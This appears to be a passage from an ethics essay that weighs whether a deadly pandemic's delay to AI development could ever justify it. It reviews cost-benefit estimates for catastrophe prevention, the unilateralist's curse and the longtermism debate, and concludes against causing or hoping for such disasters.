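US agencies judge road safety and pollution rules by comparing their cost with the value of the lives they save. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a ten-year US programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and wastewater monitoring for new diseases, as well as work on nuclear and AI risk. They expect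 it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even without counting later generations. With a 0.5-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

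The least certain input, the 0.1 points, is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley think the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every 1,000 worlds that fit the present evidence. The total also doesn't show that the pandemic measures are worth their price. They account for about $300 billion of the programme's estimated $320 billion cost, and the much cheaper work on AI and nuclear weapons might provide most of the benefit.

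A separate calculation fills that gap by considering only pandemics about as bad as COVID-19. One estimate puts that pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. If such pandemics happen about once a century, that would cut the risk by a fifth, which Shulman and Thornley think is easy to achieve. The benefit is only slightly more than the cost of the pandemic measures, about $30 billion a year. But the $16 trillion estimate is based on 625,000 American deaths, about half the number since confirmed, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing anything worse. The argument about delay barely affects this result, because COVID-19 caused no visible slowdown in AI.

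A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity might well delay AI, but the delay would offset only a small part of the harm to people now alive. In the running example, the pandemic lowers a random person's chance of surviving from 80% to 73.4%. Without any benefit from delay, that chance would fall to 72%. The delay therefore offsets 1.4 of the 8 percentage points the person would otherwise lose, which makes preventing the pandemic about 18% less valuable. If the delay is two years, prevention is about 7% less valuable.

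Someone who also counts all future generations could still think that 1.6 points of existential risk outweigh the deaths. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on counting all future generations, because doing so would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject, for example, deep cuts to pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies.

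They also think such a policy would reduce existential risk only slightly more than one based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because that analysis already justifies the best measures and each measure leaves less risk for the next to reduce. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point. Halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point.

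### Pandemics that could kill everyone

Nobody can design a prevention programme that separates the pandemics that would cause extinction from those humanity would survive. The relevant quantity is therefore *e*, the chance that a pandemic on this scale causes extinction. In the running example, an *e* of about 2% cancels the benefit of a five-year delay, and 0.8% cancels that of a two-year delay.

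For engineered pandemics, *e* is probably well above both limits. The 2008 survey implies about 20%. Ord estimates a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics over a century. Shulman and Thornley combine Metaculus forecasts to get a 7.6% chance that, at some point before 2100, an engineered disease reduces the population by at least a tenth within five years. These estimates come from different people and measure slightly different things, but they would have to be badly wrong for their ratio to fall to 2%. Preventing engineered pandemics therefore probably lowers existential risk, even if living through one would also lower it. For natural pandemics, the survey implies about 1%, which is too close to the limits to tell whether preventing them lowers existential risk.

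### Whether to hurry AI as a defence

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) disputes the view that humanity should build superintelligent AI quickly because it could stop engineered pandemics. It argues that AI would increase the danger before reducing it. Nobody yet knows enough biology to make a disease that would kill everyone. AI speeds up biology in general, so it brings that knowledge closer even if every AI system refuses to help with weapons. If AI fits a century of progress into ten years, a danger that people would otherwise have faced in 2126 arrives by 2036.

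According to the post, the danger in 2036 might be no greater than it would have been in 2126 without AI, but governments would have a tenth of the time to prepare. The danger would end only when AI became powerful enough to control all biological research, and the post expresses doubt that people could remain in charge of such a world. If AI reached that point quickly, the dangerous period would be shorter, but there would also be less time to solve alignment.

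If this is right, AI itself causes part of the background risk, so delaying AI adds less to *H* than the running example assumes. That strengthens the case for any kind of delay, and also for preventing pandemics, because vaccines and monitoring take years to build and the danger may rise before AI can help much with defence. A pandemic would be a poor way to gain those years, since it would use up the medical supplies and staff that defence needs.

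One reader objected that AI would also speed up managing dangerous research. In software, defenders with a short head start can fix the flaws a new AI system is able to find before attackers exploit them. Another reader thought defenders have the advantage in software but that nobody knows whether they do in biology. This reader believed the United States was less prepared than before COVID-19, because people had lost trust in health authorities and governments had cut budgets.

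The record of past biological attacks is somewhat reassuring. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Knowledge alone evidently doesn't lead many people to attack, but this record is weak evidence about accidents or about weapons that nobody could make before.

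### The same years without the deaths

If the benefit comes from having more time, a deliberate slowdown is the natural alternative to a pandemic. In the running example, an agreed five-year delay would carry the same 18.4% total risk as the pandemic, but a random person's chance of surviving would be 81.6% rather than 73.4%, before subtracting ordinary deaths. Safety researchers would still be alive and could keep working. Governments could also choose when to pause, and end the pause early if it was doing harm.

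A slowdown also has drawbacks. A researcher writing in Scientific American rejects shutting AI down because people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley likewise consider it a burden on people now alive if very cautious rules deprive them of cures for diseases. But Martin and Pindyck estimate that killing a tenth of the population is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 41%. A five-year slowdown would be unlikely to do nearly that much harm. A more serious problem is the hardware overhang, which would probably be bigger after a ban on large training runs than after a pandemic.

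It is also unclear whether rivals would keep to an agreement to slow AI development. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a small precedent. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the safety concerns. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But it lasted less than a year, and most participants belonged to one profession. An AI slowdown would have to hold for years among companies and countries with far more to gain by breaking it.

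Even if no slowdown is possible, safety research is a better option than a pandemic. Without any delay, total risk in the running example is the AI risk, so research that lowered it from 20% to 18.4% would reduce total risk as much as the pandemic would.

### Causing a catastrophe

Many moral views include constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to people even for a good result. One of the most widely accepted constraints forbids killing people as a means of helping others. It would forbid causing the pandemic whether total risk fell to 18.4% or to 5%. Some people think such a constraint may be broken when enough is at stake. They would still need to know what is at stake, and in the running example an *m* of 1.09 is enough to turn the benefit into a harm.

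Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, have no such rule, but they have strong reasons to reach the same verdict. The deaths would be close to certain, whereas the fall in risk depends on numbers nobody can measure. Anyone who acted on an estimate of that fall would also probably have overestimated it.

Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that *N* people could each take some action alone, that all of them want what is best for everyone, and that the action would in fact do harm. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them does is

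1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

This rises towards 1 as *N* grows, even if nobody is biased. Whoever makes the most favourable error decides, much as the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win an auction.

Suppose *m* is really 1.2, so the pandemic would raise total risk to 22%. Twenty people estimate *m* independently, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each has about a 13% chance of estimating *m* below 1.09 and concluding that the pandemic would lower the risk. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 94%.

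Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, or each can assume that their own estimate is the most favourable and lower it accordingly, as a careful bidder does. People can also follow the law or a majority vote while continuing to disagree, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". They leave open whether everyone affected should have a vote, which would include the people at risk of dying in the pandemic.

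The main objection is that dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by defying their peers, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may have made people too obedient in the past. Even if the objection holds for whistleblowers, it doesn't apply to mass killing, which is irreversible and has no proven record of doing good.

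Tomasik would never support catastrophes, even if the calculation favoured them, because he wants to cooperate with the many people who care about preventing them. Working against so many others, he argues in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, would be unwise by any reasonable rule for getting along in society. He adds that people should probably still oppose catastrophes whenever doing so takes very few resources. Even someone who ignored other people's wishes would be unlikely to find catastrophes the most effective way to influence the future.

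His argument is more convincing because he fears that a surviving civilisation would spread suffering, so he has less reason than most people to want humanity to survive no matter what. But the argument is less secure than a constraint, because it depends on other people objecting and being able to withdraw their cooperation.

### Hoping for one

A person could want a catastrophe to happen without doing anything to cause it. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who thinks AI threatens humanity's existence but knows that no party has the political support to ban it. The regulator believes an accident is the most likely way to win that support, so they don't require significant safety measures. This regulator intends the accident's victims to suffer so that others will benefit, which treats them as a mere means.

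Another regulator might enforce equally weak rules to promote economic growth, while foreseeing that an accident could follow. The doctrine of double effect holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm one foresees but doesn't intend, even when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. According to the doctrine, the second regulator doesn't use anyone as a means. Most versions also require the benefit to be large enough to justify the harm, so weak rules could still be wrong.

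Vredenburgh argues that waiting for an accident works only if the accident is severe enough to lead to a ban but not so severe that it destroys humanity. Officials who accept the constraint can't aim for such an accident, so humanity's survival would depend largely on luck.

The same distinction separates a health official who cuts spending on pandemic prevention to fund cancer treatment from one who cuts it because they want a pandemic to delay AI. The second official could not defend the cut by claiming to intend only the closed factories and offices, with the deaths as a side effect, because the loss of people is part of what would slow the research. A deliberate slowdown could also close the same offices without killing anyone.

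A consequentialist would care about the official's motive mainly because of what it might lead to. An official who hopes for a disaster has a reason to ignore warnings and resist later safeguards. A private citizen's hope has no such direct effect, so the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply to it, although it could bias their judgement of the evidence. People can also recognise a disaster's good effects without hoping for one. Historians who think the Black Death raised survivors' wages, for example, don't want another plague.

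### Failing to prevent one, or putting something else first

A constraint against killing doesn't by itself require anyone to stop a pandemic. A reader of Peter Singer's essay *The Hinge of History* (2021) argued that failing to act can itself be an atrocity, citing rich countries' failure to intervene in the Rwandan genocide. Another reader answered that people can have a duty to prevent atrocities and a stronger duty never to commit one, even to prevent something worse. On that view, a minister who could cheaply stop the pandemic but let it spread for the sake of the delay would do a grave wrong, though perhaps not as grave as starting it.

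Giving prevention a lower priority is much easier to defend, because every budget leaves out something worthwhile. A donor who pays for AI safety research instead of vaccines may think the research will save more lives. That choice doesn't treat the deaths as useful, and neither the constraint nor the unilateralist's curse counts against it.

The case for spending less on prevention depends on whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and a possible delay to AI is only a small part of that comparison. Governments probably spend too little already. Shulman and Thornley put US spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019 and find little increase since. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh gives reasons to expect governments to underspend: much of the benefit of reducing extinction risk goes to other countries and later generations,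 and competition rewards new capabilities more than safety.

A donor who leaves pandemic prevention to others also differs from one who lobbies to weaken other people's protection. Such lobbying interferes with work that others value, so Tomasik's argument about cooperation applies to it in full.

### Whether long-term reasoning excuses mass harm

Critics worry that people would stop observing these distinctions in practice if they came to believe that the far future matters most. Torres made this charge in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Torres thinks it gives people a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise atrocities, and quotes Bostrom's description of the worst disasters in history as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Bostrom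 also called a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

The worry has a basis in arithmetic. Torres cites a paper by Greaves and MacAskill which supposes that 10^14 people are still to come. On that assumption, lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. By the same calculation, lowering it by only 0.0008 percentage points would outweigh the more than 800 million deaths in the imagined pandemic.

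But a rise of 0.0008 points would count just as heavily against the pandemic, and nobody can tell whether the risk would rise or fall. Large numbers of future people make that question more important but no easier to answer. This reply is enough to reject the case for the pandemic on current evidence. If much better evidence showed that the pandemic would lower the risk, only a constraint or an argument like Tomasik's would rule it out.

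Defenders of longtermism also say that Torres quotes selectively. Right after the line about a small misstep, Bostrom suggests that people should perhaps view both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Many longtermists aren't utilitarians, and someone can believe that future people matter while accepting a rule against killing people alive today.

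Singer recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He doesn't accuse today's longtermists of being willing to commit atrocities, but he points out that Marx never imagined the terror that a regime would carry out in his name. His examples of such work are relieving poverty and improving education, though one reader doubted that these reduce the risk as much as more targeted work does. Preventing pandemics fits his advice better, because it protects people alive now and removes a possible cause of extinction.

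Another reader thought that Singer's warning would count against too many views, since people could misuse any view that ranks some problems above others, including his own concern for animals. Someone answered that views with firm rights rule out atrocities on principle, whereas a utilitarian rules them out only because of their expected consequences. So the people who should worry most about the charge seem to be those who accept no constraints and also trust their own estimates.

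Shulman and Thornley take seriously the worry that longtermists with power would impose heavy burdens on the public for the sake of future generations. People who fear this may shut longtermists out of politics, which would leave both present and future people worse off. Shulman and Thornley compare the problem to Parfit's story of a driver who will rescue a stranded traveller only if he believes the traveller will pay him later. The traveller does best by being someone who really would pay. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should likewise commit themselves to policies that their fellow citizens accept, and keep to them even when they calculate that another policy would be better.
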